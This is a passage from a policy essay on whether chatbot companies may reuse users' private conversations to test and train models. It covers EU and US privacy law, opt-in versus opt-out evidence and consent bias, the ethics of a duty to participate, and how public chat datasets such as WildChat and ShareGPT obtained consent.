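The company must then show that it needs the data, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably work just as well. This depends on what the test measures. A company that only wants to rank models would struggle to call Nadia's chat necessary, since invented scenarios can do that about as well. A company that wants to predict how often a model will fail has a stronger case, because recent private chats gave better forecasts than WildChat did, though it is not obvious that the gap is wide enough. The EDPB quotes an adviser to the Court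 of Justice who argued in 2008 that a less intrusive alternative only has to "perform adequately", and WildChat might meet that standard. A hand-picked item is harder to defend than a random sample, since the safety team could invent two sisters with the same problem.

Finally, the company must weigh its interest against those of the people in the data. Relevant factors include how private the information is, how many people it concerns, whether any are children, and what users could reasonably expect. Mentioning a use of data in a privacy policy does not prove that users expected it. The EDPB cites a 2023 judgment against Meta, in which the Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could outweigh users' interests, given the scale of the processing and how little users could have expected it. Meta had combined people's data from its own services and other companies' websites, so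 the judgment is only a rough guide for a chatbot company that tests its own product on its own chats. Safeguards that go beyond the GDPR's requirements count in the company's favour. Examples are replacing real names with fake ones and waiting between collecting data and using it, so that people have time to object.

This weighing usually favors testing more than training. A trained model's weights may retain personal data, which the EDPB calls "absorbed", and someone may later be able to extract the data. A private test doesn't change the weights, and the company can delete the item the day Nadia complains. The advantage is smaller if staff read the test items, because new people may keep reading the same conversation for years if the benchmark is fixed.

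Nadia would also have a right to object. She may have to give reasons related to her own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Legitimate interests therefore works roughly like an opt-out rule, except that the company can sometimes refuse the opt-out.

### New purposes and research

Even with a legal basis, a company must specify its purposes when it collects data and may not later use the data in a way that is incompatible with them. This is the principle of purpose limitation. A company could name safety testing as a purpose from the start, but the EDPB expects some detail, such as the type of model and what it will do. The phrase "improving our services" gives neither of these details.

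If the company did not name testing as a purpose, it must show that testing is compatible with answering Nadia. The GDPR lists five factors for judging this: the link between the old and new purposes, the context in which the company collected the data, the nature of the data, the consequences for the person, and the safeguards. According to an explanatory passage in the regulation, a compatible use needs no separate legal basis. Under the opinion, national regulators decide whether a particular use of AI data is compatible.

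The GDPR treats scientific research more generously. It counts further use of data for research as compatible with the original purpose, as long as researchers take precautions such as using no more data than they need and, where they can, data that doesn't identify people. Research has a broad meaning here that includes privately funded work and technological development. The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues has a good claim to count as research, since the team preregistered its forecasts and published its errors. A routine check before each launch, with results that never leave the company, looks more like quality control, although it may use the same chats in the same way. Training a commercial model has a weaker claim than either, because it mainly produces a model rather than knowledge that others can examine.

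The European Commission has proposed a wider definition of scientific research. Member states removed it from a first compromise text in early 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights network EDRi. But the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor supported a common definition, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*.

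### The stricter rule for health

Leila's diagnosis is the company's biggest legal problem. The GDPR bans the use of data about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and a few other subjects unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions. Explicit consent is an exception, but Nadia can consent only for herself. Another exception covers information that a person has plainly made public, but Leila told nobody in the family except her sister. The research exception needs support in EU or national law. European law therefore comes close to requiring consent to use conversations like this one, whether for testing or for training.

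The ban may also reach much further than such conversations. In its Meta judgment, which the EDPB quotes on this point, the Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that moment, the ban covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. A random sample of a million chats will contain thousands of sensitive items. Read literally, the ruling would prohibit replaying such a sample, and it makes even answering Nadia legally awkward. A company could try to filter out every mention of illness, faith or sex, but the tests would then miss many of the conversations in which a bad answer does the most harm.

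### When a company gets it wrong

If a company has already trained a model unlawfully, the consequences depend largely on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does, and the same company runs it, the EDPB wants regulators to judge case by case how far the original breach affects the model's later use. Another company that deploys the model should check where the data came from and whether a court or regulator has found a breach, which it can do only if the developer kept a record of provenance. If the developer can show that the model is anonymous, the earlier breach should not affect its operation. By the same reasoning, an unlawful test would not make it unlawful to run the model, because the test puts nothing into its weights. The company would still be responsible for the test and for any copies of the test items it kept.

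Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, tried to enforce these rules against OpenAI. In November 2024 it decided to fine the company €15 million and require it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that the Garante found OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not properly informed users. The Garante also objected to an unreported data breach and a lack of age checks.

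On March 18, 2026, the Court of Rome annulled the whole order without deciding whether the Garante's allegations were true. The law firm ADVANT Nctm explains the reasoning in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026). Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads cross-border cases. Ireland's regulator had formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary in February 2024, nine months before the fine, and the court held that the Garante should then have handed over its file. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. The Cross-Border Data Forum (2026) thinks they were difficult to contest, because OpenAI had identified no adequate legal basis when it launched ChatGPT in Europe. That criticism concerns OpenAI's conduct at the launch, and a company that has since documented its legitimate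 interests would have a better answer.

In May 2025 a German court, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne, came closer to ruling on the substance. It refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, after finding in a summary review that the company could rely on legitimate interests. Unlike Nadia's private chat, though, those were posts that people had chosen to make public.

### The Digital Omnibus

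In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of GDPR amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It includes a new Article 88c, which would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. The law firm Loyens & Loeff, in *The Digital Omnibus*, summarised the article as covering "training, testing, and validation". If that summary is right, evaluation would have the same standing as training.

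In the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, a draft of April 15, 2026 dropped the article from the proposal, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The draft of May 21 still left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On October 21 the Council agreed a position that restored it as Article 88bis.

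Readers disagree about what the new text would do. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), argues that it would automatically treat a company's interest in AI as overriding people's rights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, replies in effect that the weighing of interests would survive, because it is part of the legal basis the article relies on. Cornelißen's reading fits better with the reference to the existing rule. But noyb's worry has some basis, because a clause that singles out AI for approval might encourage regulators to assume that the company wins. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had advised in February that the article was unnecessary.

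The right to object may have become weaker between the Commission's version and the Council's. The industry network EAIF (2026) described the Commission's version as including a right to object that companies could not override, which would have let Nadia refuse outright. The Council refers instead to the ordinary right, which companies can override if they have compelling grounds.

The Council would also soften the ban on sensitive data. Cornelißen explains that such data could be in training data only if nobody set out to collect them. A company that found them would have to delete them or, where this was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. If the exception also covers test sets, it would help a company that replays a random sample that happens to include Leila's diagnosis, but not a team that chose the chat because of the diagnosis,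 since that team has found the sensitive data and should delete them.

None of this is law as of December 2026. The European Parliament had no position in late October (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to have a position in February 2027, after which the institutions still have to negotiate a final text.

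### Notice and choice in the United States

American privacy law has traditionally relied on notice and choice. A company publishes what it does with data, and people who use the service count as having accepted it. If Nadia lived in Ohio and the company's policy mentioned research and service improvement, the company could generally test models on her chat, even if she hadn't read the policy.

The main federal check is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair or deceptive business practices, so the wording of a company's promises matters. Suppose Nadia turned off "Improve the model for everyone" and most users would expect that to keep their chats out of tests as well as training. Replaying her chat in a test could then be deceptive, even if the company privately took the setting to cover only training.

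The FTC also objects to companies that quietly change their promises. In 2004 it took action against Gateway Learning, which sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers and revised its policy. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. In February 2024 it warned AI companies that it may be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and to tell them only through a surreptitious, retroactive change to the terms. This reasoning doesn't depend on whether the new use is training or testing. Anthropic's 2025 change avoided the most serious of these problems because the company showed users a notice and excluded old chats unless users resumed them.

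Companies that obtain data improperly may have to delete what they built with it. In 2021 the FTC settled with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The weight-loss company WW accepted a similar order in 2022, after the FTC alleged that its Kurbo app had collected children's data without their parents' permission.

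The 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, is the closest to chatbot testing. Ring had let staff and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms, relying on general language in its terms about improving its products. The settlement required Ring to delete data, models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Such an order could plausibly cover a benchmark made from users' chats. It would be harder to apply to a model that the company had only tested on those chats, since the model would contain nothing derived from them. All three cases ended in agreed orders, so they are better evidence of what the FTC has demanded than of what a court would impose after a trial.

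State laws add firmer rights. California's privacy act lets residents find out what a business holds about them and why, ask it to delete what it collected from them, and limit its use of sensitive information, including health information. Each right has exceptions. The most relevant here is a broad one that lets a business keep using sensitive information, even after a person limits its use, to check or maintain the quality or safety of its own service, or to improve that service. The state's regulations give the example of a car rental company that tests its text recognition software on customers' driving licences. A chatbot company could argue that the exception also covers safety tests and, because it includes improving the service, training.

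Washington State's health privacy law, in force for most businesses since March 2024, is much stricter. A company needs a consumer's consent to collect or process their health data beyond what it needs to provide the service they requested. If Nadia had been in Seattle and described her own illness, the company would probably need her permission to use the conversation in a later safety test.

### Is testing compatible with answering a question?

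If a company never named testing as a purpose, much depends on whether testing counts as a compatible purpose. California's act similarly allows another disclosed purpose if it is compatible with the context in which the business collected the information.

The best argument for compatibility is that a company can't responsibly offer a chatbot without checking how it behaves. Nadia wanted a sensible answer about her sister, and the test checks whether the next model would give one. Most users would be more alarmed if a company released a model without realistic tests than if it ran them. Replay also detects failures that nobody had thought to test for. Nadia is little affected if software does the grading, the company promptly deletes the sample, and the only result is a count. Nobody makes a decision about her, and the model does not learn from her words. The argument is weaker for training,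 because the model does learn from her words and because training serves the company's wish for a better product as much as anyone's safety.

The best argument against this is that "safety" can justify almost anything. A company may call a model's rudeness or poor arithmetic a safety matter, and if every test that improves a product is compatible with using the product, purpose limitation restricts very little. Nadia was asking for advice in what felt like a private conversation. She gains nothing when the company uses her conversation about her sister's illness to test a later model, which she may never use. The details that would make a safety team want the conversation as a test also make it sensitive.

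The case for compatibility is fairly strong when a company replays a random sample of recent chats once and then deletes it. The case is much weaker when the company hand-picks Nadia's chat for a permanent benchmark, where people may read it for years. There is almost no case if the company publishes the item, because Nadia asked her question to get advice, not to make it available for strangers to download.

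## Should users be asked first, or is a chance to opt out enough?

A company can ask Nadia before testing models on her chat even where the law doesn't require her consent. Opt-in and opt-out rules give the same result for users who have made a choice and acted on it, so the difference matters only for those who have done nothing, which is probably most chatbot users.

Opt-in gives the company clear permission, which it can record and show to anyone who asks. It also gives the company a reason to explain its request well, since it gets data only from users who agree. Under opt-out, the company gets more data when fewer people notice the setting, so it has little reason to make the setting prominent.

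The main argument for opt-out is coverage. A test that predicts how a model will behave with everybody needs chats from all kinds of users, and people who volunteer for research are often unusual. A private test also does most users no harm, so it may be reasonable to expect the few who object to change a setting. But users who don't opt out may agree, not care or not know about the choice, and the company's records look the same in each case.

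### How much the default decides

The clearest evidence on defaults concerns medical records. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures* (de Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 15 studies in which researchers sought permission to reuse patients' health data. Only one compared opt-in and opt-out directly. Researchers in South Australia wanted to link infants' vaccination records to hospital records to look for side effects. They randomly assigned 1,129 mothers to receive either an opt-in or an opt-out letter.

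When asked to opt in, 21% of the mothers gave permission, while 96% raised no objection when given the chance to opt out. Every mother who answered the opt-in letter said yes, so the other 79% were silent and may not have been opposed. The type of letter would have determined whether roughly three quarters of the mothers were in the study.

A letter is easy to ignore, though, and opt-in does not always produce a small sample. Consent ranged from 19% to 99% across the studies that used opt-in. About 90% of patients agreed when staff asked in writing during registration or intake, compared with 57% when researchers asked by post. The figures come from separate studies of different patients, so the method of asking may not explain the whole gap. Still, they suggest that many opt-in samples are small because people never get round to answering.

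A chatbot company can ask on screen instead of by post, with neither answer selected, and wait until the user picks one. This is called a required choice, and it means the company doesn't have to interpret silence. Anthropic came close in 2025, but its switch was already on. A company that selected neither answer in advance shouldn't count on 90% agreement, since people may trust a hospital more than a chatbot company, but it could well get more than 21%.

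### Do users know about the setting?

Opt-out is easiest to defend when people know that their data may be used unless they refuse. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, surveyed 906 people in Britain who used a chatbot at least once a week. In the summer of 2024, 54% did not know that companies could use their data to improve a model, and another 10% believed that companies did not do so. Only 14% knew that they could opt out of training and 77% were unsure, so most of these users cannot have decided to stay opted in.

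Publicity since then may have raised those figures, but more recent studies still find that few people use or understand the controls. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) examined people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, as Nadia more or less did. Of the participants who were shown a training opt-out, 14% had used one in such conversations. The problem they raised most often was confusion about how training works, and the opt-out reassured them much less than being able to delete their chats. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American users for *From Awareness to Practice* (2026) and found that few read privacy policies closely. They recruited partly through social media and friends, so their percentages may not hold for the general public.

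One small experiment gives some reason to doubt that people who don't know about a setting are happy with it. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, gave ten computer science students everyday tasks in a simulated version of ChatGPT, without telling them that the study was about privacy. In one session the students mostly concentrated on the tasks. In another, a panel with a shortcut to the training opt-out appeared whenever they tried to send a message containing names, addresses or similar details. The students became more aware of the opt-out and used it more. With only ten students, the study can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere, and a warning panel may itself push people towards caution. But if computer science students overlook the setting until someone shows it to them, other users' inaction is weak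 evidence of what they want.

### The people missing from the sample

Opt-in can bias the test toward users who consent. Suppose a new model gives a harmful answer in 1% of chats from users who allow testing and in 4% of chats from everyone else. The company can replay only the first group's chats, so it reports 1% no matter how many people consent. The true rate is *c* × 1% + (1 − *c*) × 4%, where *c* is the share of all chats that come from consenting users.

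| Share of chats from consenting users | Rate the company reports | True rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 3.7% |
| 21% (as in the opt-in letters) | 1% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 1% | 1.6% |
| 96% (as in the opt-out letters) | 1% | 1.1% |

Replaying more chats from the same consenting users would only make the company more certain of the wrong number. With 10% consent, the true rate would be 3.7 times the reported one, whereas OpenAI's forecasts are typically off by a factor of 1.5. Even with 80% consent, the error would be slightly larger than a factor of 1.5. OpenAI's check could not have revealed such a problem, because the real traffic it used for comparison also came only from users who had allowed model improvement.

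The 1% and 4% figures are invented, but people with riskier conversations could plausibly be more likely to refuse. People who write about an illness, a debt or an affair have more to lose if a stranger reads it, and bad answers on those subjects also do more damage. The bias could run the other way if the people who refuse are mostly careful programmers asking about code.

Medical research has found such gaps. In a New Zealand study of breast cancer that de Man and colleagues reviewed, about 90% of patients with invasive cancer agreed to have their data on a register. The cancer had spread to other parts of the body in 3% of the patients who consented and 13% of the others. A register of only consenting patients would show a figure of 3%, when the true figure was about 4%. Some of the patients who did not consent may never have received a consent form, so refusal may not explain the whole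 difference. In the Australian trial, mothers who opted in tended to be older, better educated and better off than those who did not. There were no significant differences of this kind in the opt-out group.

How much this bias matters depends on what the company wants to learn. If it affects two models about equally, the company can still tell which one behaves better, even though both measured rates are wrong. But if the company wants to forecast how often a model will fail, the bias will make the forecast wrong too.

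A company can also check for bias before it gives up on asking. It could contact a few hundred randomly chosen users who never answered, explain the test more fully, perhaps pay them, and see whether the model fails more often in their chats. Ploug (2020) argues in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* that the mere possibility of consent bias is a weak reason to make anyone take part. De Man and colleagues describe a Dutch code of conduct for health research with a similar standard. It requires consent unless asking would produce a low or selective response that researchers cannot correct for. Even then, the research must serve the public interest, and patients can still object. A chatbot company that adopted this standard would have to show that asking for consent had spoiled its sample before it switched to opt-out.

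### What ChatGPT users find appropriate

Surveys can also examine whether people care about being asked. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) bases its survey on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. The theory holds that privacy requires information to move in ways that fit the setting in which somebody shared it, not that it stay secret. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist, but would be appalled if the doctor told the patient's employer.

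The theory describes any such flow by five features: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the information moves. When Leila told her sister Nadia about her diagnosis, the principle was confidentiality. Nadia then shared this with a chatbot to get advice. If the company passes the chat to its safety team, the information stays the same, but the recipient and the terms change. Contextual integrity focuses on whether people would accept those changes, which a privacy policy alone cannot settle.

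Tran and colleagues gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 very short stories each about the sharing of their own ChatGPT conversations. Each story combined seven details at random, including who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had been asked, merely informed, or not informed. Participants rated on 100-point scales how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them. Because the details varied independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one.

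Not being informed lowered the appropriateness rating by 4.15 points compared with being asked for consent in advance. Being informed without being asked lowered it by only 0.37 points, which was not statistically significant. Given the standard error, an average drop of more than about two points is unlikely. The published table's t-value of −5.42 would make the 0.37-point difference highly significant, but it is probably a misprint, because the estimate and its standard error imply about −0.52, which fits the reported p-value of 0.60.

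Purpose made no significant difference either. Participants rated sharing to study AI's risks to society about the same as sharing to improve users' experience with AI. Leaving in details that identified the user lowered the rating by about two points.

The survey gives some support to the view that a company only needs to tell users about safety tests, but it has several weaknesses as a guide to policy. Participants who read that they had been "informed" did not learn whether they could refuse, so the vignettes did not test an opt-out. The vignettes also all described sharing chats with somebody else, such as a hospital or a technology company, and none described a chatbot company testing its own product. Ratings were also low throughout. Asking users first seems to have made sharing less unwelcome, but even when the user had been asked and the chats had been anonymised and stripped of identifying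 details, the estimated rating for the study's reference case was 41, below the neutral midpoint of 50.

Some of the missing effects are also hard to believe, since participants seemed not to care whether their chats went to a hospital or an insurance company, or whether the purpose was research or advertising. They may distrust all sharing equally, as Tran and colleagues suggest. They may also have read the vignettes quickly. In a pilot, requiring at least five seconds on each vignette made the survey noticeably longer, so some people had evidently been spending less time than that. The researchers dropped the requirement because participants disliked it. The three details that did affect ratings came in the last three sentences of each vignette, where a hurried reader may have been most likely to notice them.

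Hypothetical ratings also can't show what people would do about a real chat. In the same survey, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice. Some may have decided the advice was worth the risk, and others may not have thought about the risk while typing. An average also hides the few people who would mind very much, whom a consent rule is partly meant to protect.

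### Is there a duty to help?

A safety test might seem to deserve more cooperation than an advertising campaign, whatever the survey found. Bioethicists have long debated whether people owe similar cooperation to medical research. The usual view is that volunteering is admirable but optional, like giving blood, but in 2005 the philosopher John Harris argued that it is a moral duty. *Privacy revisited?*, a paper on biobanks, which store human tissue for research, summarises his two arguments. The first is that people have a duty not to harm others, and by staying out of research they allow preventable diseases to persist. The second is that fairness requires a contribution, because everyone has benefited from earlier research. *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, a reply to Harris's critic Iain Brassington, argues that the duty rests on both principles, not only on the benefits of past research.

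*The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer, 2009) accepts that people have a duty to take part in research but rejects the two usual arguments for it. The first, that people must do whatever helps others, would also require them to give away much of their money. The second, that people who don't take part are freeloading, fails because a patient who refuses to join a trial doesn't add to the burden on those who have already joined, unlike a neighbour who leaves others to pay more for a speed hump.

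Their own argument is that medical knowledge is a public good, like clean air. One person's use of it leaves no less for others, and it is impractical to exclude anyone. Such goods tend to be in short supply because people benefit from them whether or not they contribute. Since everyone gains from the system that produces medical knowledge, everyone should do a fair share to support it. A good reason, such as a heavy burden or a religious objection, can override this duty, and nobody has to join every trial.

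Critics doubt that research has this special claim on people. Ploug points out that somebody who wants to prevent harm can donate a kidney or give money to famine relief, often with more certain results. On this view, people have at most an "imperfect" duty, a general duty to help others that lets each person decide how. *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, a 2026 study, reports a related objection from Müller, who denies that citizens must share health data to develop medical AI. Müller argues that the duty to rescue someone in immediate danger depends on a direct relation between two people, which is absent when a patient hands over data. Critics also commonly object that people already pay for research through taxes and the price of treatment. Schaefer and colleagues reply that trials are short of participants as well as money.

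### From hospitals to chatbots

Schaefer and colleagues assume in their argument that researchers publish what they learn, but companies that test chatbots do so only sometimes. OpenAI published its replay method and its errors, so other developers can learn from Nadia's chat if it was in the sample. If a company keeps its test results to itself, the main product is a better chatbot, which economists would call a private good because the company can sell it to some people and withhold it from others. Some of the benefit still reaches outsiders, since a model that refuses to help a stalker protects people who have never used it. A duty to contribute is therefore most plausible when a test concerns harm to the public and the company publishes the findings.

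The small burden on users also favours a duty. Schaefer and colleagues imagine a patient who must undergo extra blood draws and scans, while Nadia would have to do nothing. But Ploug argues that the harms of sharing records include lost trust as well as leaks. He cites studies in which 12% to 15% of patients withheld information from health workers because of privacy worries. If Nadia feared that staff might read her chat, she might leave out the illness and get worse advice. The company would also get less realistic conversations, which would defeat the purpose of using real ones.

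*Is there a duty to participate in digital epidemiology?* (Mittelstadt, Benzler and colleagues, 2018) considers a closer parallel, the use of social media data to study disease. It argues that the duty to share existing data depends on whether the threat is imminent and whether the research is likely to help. The duty is strong if both hold and moderate if only one does. OpenAI's results make it plausible that replay helps, but a chatbot that pretends to have searched the web is not an imminent threat, so the duty would be moderate at best. It would be stronger for a model that might soon help somebody make a weapon. But replay is poor at finding such rare failures, so users' conversations are least useful in the cases where the duty to share them would be strongest.

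Even if users had a strong duty to take part, the company would still have to ask them. If Robert has often lent Samantha his tools, she may have a duty to lend him hers, but he still can't take them without asking. Schaefer and colleagues say explicitly that their argument doesn't affect informed consent or the right to withdraw. They want to change people's attitude to the request, so that people agree to take part unless they have a good reason not to.

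That sounds like an opt-out rule, and *Inclusion of Residual Tissue in Biobanks* notes that a duty to participate can support one for leftover hospital tissue. This argument is reasonable when patients know about the arrangement and can easily refuse, but it is much weaker for chatbots if only about one user in seven knows they can refuse. A safety purpose gives Nadia a reason to agree and the company a reason to explain the test well, but it doesn't mean she has agreed to something she doesn't know about.

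### Asking about each conversation

A company could ask for permission one conversation at a time. Nadia might agree to share a chat about a recipe but not the one about Leila, and a single account setting does not let her make that choice. If the company asks at the end of a chat, she also knows what she has written, which she could not have known when she opened the account.

Feedback buttons, which can send a whole conversation to the company when a user taps thumbs-down, are a poor model for consent. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) examined 32 products that ask for feedback on AI features. Some gave no privacy notice in their mobile versions, and some sent the feedback as soon as the user tapped a ready-made answer, with no chance to confirm. The researchers also tested their own design with 13 eBay users, who disagreed about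 whether the thumbs referred to the latest output or to the whole feature. That design included a link to unsend the feedback, and any button that shares a conversation should have one.

Asking after every chat would cause fatigue, since people soon stop reading a question they see repeatedly. Asking so specifically may also lower consent. In the opt-in studies reviewed by de Man and colleagues, 90% of people agreed to broad future use of their records and 79% agreed to a particular study, though these were different groups. Selection bias could also get worse, because users would hold back their most sensitive conversations and leave the company to test its model on mundane ones. Asking about a small random sample of chats would reduce the fatigue but not this bias.

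### Separate switches, and payment

Separate switches for training and testing would be simpler. Some people who now refuse everything would presumably allow testing, which might make the test sample more complete. The change should also be practical, because developers already need to keep test items out of training data so that a model can't score well by memorizing them.

The two switches could have different defaults. Training could be opt-in, while a one-off private replay could be opt-out after a notice that users see or, better, a required choice. Neither switch should cover publication. The replay switch would need a concrete label, such as "Use my chats to check new models before release. Staff may read some of them." Putting it deep in the same menu as the training switch would help very few people, since so many have never noticed that one.

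Payment would at least make users notice that they are giving something up. Tran and colleagues asked participants whether they would give chatbots access to various kinds of data in exchange for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Average willingness was 61 out of 100 for chatbot history and well below 50 for search history, email and devices. Willingness to share chatbot history was 63 when the only reward was more personalised replies, so the subscription made no obvious difference. The researchers added these questions after registering their study plan, and the questions did not mention staff reading chats or using them in tests.

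Schaefer and colleagues warn that large payments can lead people to overlook risks. Payment would also attract people who need the money, which replaces one selection bias with another. It is a poor fit for conversations like Nadia's, because she would be paid for information about her sister. Payment seems more useful for a limited purpose, such as persuading some of the users who ignored the original question to answer it, so that the company can estimate how much they differ from those who answered.

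### Letting a panel decide

All these designs still rely on each user to understand the request. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) considers this unrealistic and proposes "consent assemblies" instead. Each assembly would be a randomly selected group with roughly the same mix of ages, incomes and backgrounds as the affected population. Its members would hear from the company and others with a stake, discuss the proposal, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. Ireland has used similar bodies to consider same-sex marriage and abortion. One of the paper's two scenarios is permission to train generative AI. The paper presents the idea as a speculative design and leaves trials to future research.

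An assembly could spend days on questions that a user now settles in a second, such as how long a test item should last and who may read it. It could also include people like Leila, who appear in chats without having an account. But other people would be giving permission for Nadia. They might reasonably approve a test that she would hate, and their vote would not count as her consent under the GDPR. The assembly's value would also depend on who chose the experts and whether the company had to follow its decisions. An assembly therefore seems better suited to setting the terms of an opt-out than to replacing one. For instance, it could decide that a company may replay a random sample once and must delete it within a month, while Nadia kept a setting that excluded all her chats.

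## How do public chat datasets obtain consent, and does it carry over to benchmarks made from them?

University researchers can rarely see a company's logs, so they collect conversations themselves and often publish them. People the users never dealt with can then decide how the conversations are used. Someone who downloads a dataset in 2026 can turn a conversation from 2023 into a test item without knowing what the user agreed to, and the user will probably never find out.

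### Five ways to collect a conversation

WildChat came from two free chatbots that people could use without an account. Ai2, the American research institute behind the dataset, says users got free access "in exchange for consensual chat history collection". LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from the website that hosts Chatbot Arena, where visitors could talk to 25 models. They first had to accept the site's terms of use. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) write that this "gives us their consent and allows us to release conversation data".

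ShareGPT was a browser extension that turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link, and other people later gathered the linked conversations into datasets. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) introduced ShareLM, a plugin that records conversations as people have them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) built InVivoGPT through data donation. They paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under the GDPR's right of access, and received 138,000 conversations.

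| Dataset | How people agreed | Publication | Reuse | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **WildChat** | Pressed "I Agree" before chatting | Chats and device details "may be published, shared with third parties" | Research, security and new products, "including commercial applications" | Not mentioned |
| **LMSYS-Chat-1M** | Accepted the site's terms of use | The site could distribute conversations | By mid-2023, an open licence that allows commercial use | Users must not seek it; replies might be offensive |
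| **ShareGPT** | Clicked a button to create a link | Anyone with the link could read the chat | No clear notice about research | No clear notice |
| **ShareLM** | Installed a plugin and confirmed its terms | Conversations "will be publicly released" | An open dataset for researchers and model developers | Users may report chats that threaten, defame or expose others |
| **InVivoGPT** | Gave informed consent to one study | No sharing with third parties | That study, then deletion within three years of its end | Researchers explained the risks of donating |

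If Nadia had asked WildChat's chatbot about Leila, she would have been warned more plainly than most ChatGPT users are that strangers might read her words. She would have had to accept a short notice before she could start chatting. The notice also covered technical details such as her IP address, which the public dataset contains in scrambled form along with the user's state and country. But she would have agreed before she knew what she was going to write, in return for free use of a service that otherwise cost money. The notice contained no advice to leave out names or illnesses, and no instructions for having a chat removed. *Trust No Bot* (2024) documents that many people did write about sensitive matters.

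The lack of accounts protects users' identities, but it also means that nobody can contact them about a new use, so the first notice has to cover every later use. Ai2 suspects that anonymity encouraged conversations people would have avoided on a service that required registration. Karnam and colleagues worry instead that people hold back when they know researchers are recording them. Both could be true of different users, and either would make the chats less typical of ordinary use.

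Terms of use are a weaker basis for consent than a dedicated consent screen, because people expect them to set rules for using the site and seldom read them. Many visitors may still have known what they were agreeing to, since Zheng and colleagues say most were hobbyists and researchers trying out new models. The dataset's treatment of harmful content is harder to defend. OpenAI's moderation software flagged about 5% of the conversations, and the researchers kept them so that others could study safety. Most of the flagged chats were sexual, but 863 concerned self-harm. A term forbidding harmful use is adequate warning for people who intend to misuse the site, but it does little for someone in distress, who would not think of their own message as misuse and may not realise that researchers will be especially interested in it.

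ShareLM gives its users more control. A banner shows that the plugin is recording and lets them pause it, and each conversation stays on their computer for 24 hours, during which they can delete it. The terms warn that users might be identifiable from what they write, and that once the dataset is released, somebody has probably saved a copy. In a trial with ten people, half used the window where they could rate or delete their chats. Sharing is still the default, so a user who forgets about the plugin for a day publishes whatever they wrote.

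Unlike WildChat's users, InVivoGPT participants could know what was in their conversations when they agreed to share them. Most of the chats already existed, so participants could not have behaved differently in them because researchers were watching. The conversations averaged six exchanges, compared with 2.6 among a sample of WildChat's most active users. Participants received $5 for their conversations and could earn a few dollars more for a survey and other files. They shared about 460 conversations each, so the $5 came to roughly one cent per conversation, and few people can have reread them all before agreeing.

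The protections also make InVivoGPT unsuitable as a public benchmark. Karnam and colleagues promised to keep the data on secure servers and eventually delete them, so other researchers cannot download the conversations or check a test made from them. However, they labeled the chats by sending the text to GPT-4o, a model from the company that had supplied the histories.

### Is posting a link consent to research?

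In *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data*, Deng, Zhao and Huang (2023) studied users' topics and moods in two ShareGPT datasets from Hugging Face, the larger of which contained about 88,000 usable conversations. They reasoned that people who used the ShareGPT extension had "willingly consented to the collection and sharing of their interactions".

ShareGPT users had to click to share each conversation, which is more deliberate than leaving a setting on. But they were agreeing to a web page that other people could open. Don-Yehiya and colleagues report that the extension collected over 400,000 conversations, and that 90,000 of them became a dataset before the extension's operators shut down the interface that gave access to them. Users' choices don't seem to have determined which conversations ended up in the dataset.

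People can easily misjudge who will see a chat they share. In 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users who created a link to a conversation tick a box to make it discoverable, with smaller text explaining that it could appear in web searches. That July, journalists found thousands of these conversations through Google, including some about mental health and relationships. OpenAI quickly withdrew the option, saying that it gave people too many chances to share things by accident. These users had created a link and then chosen to make the chat discoverable, whereas ShareGPT users took only one step, which had nothing to do with research.

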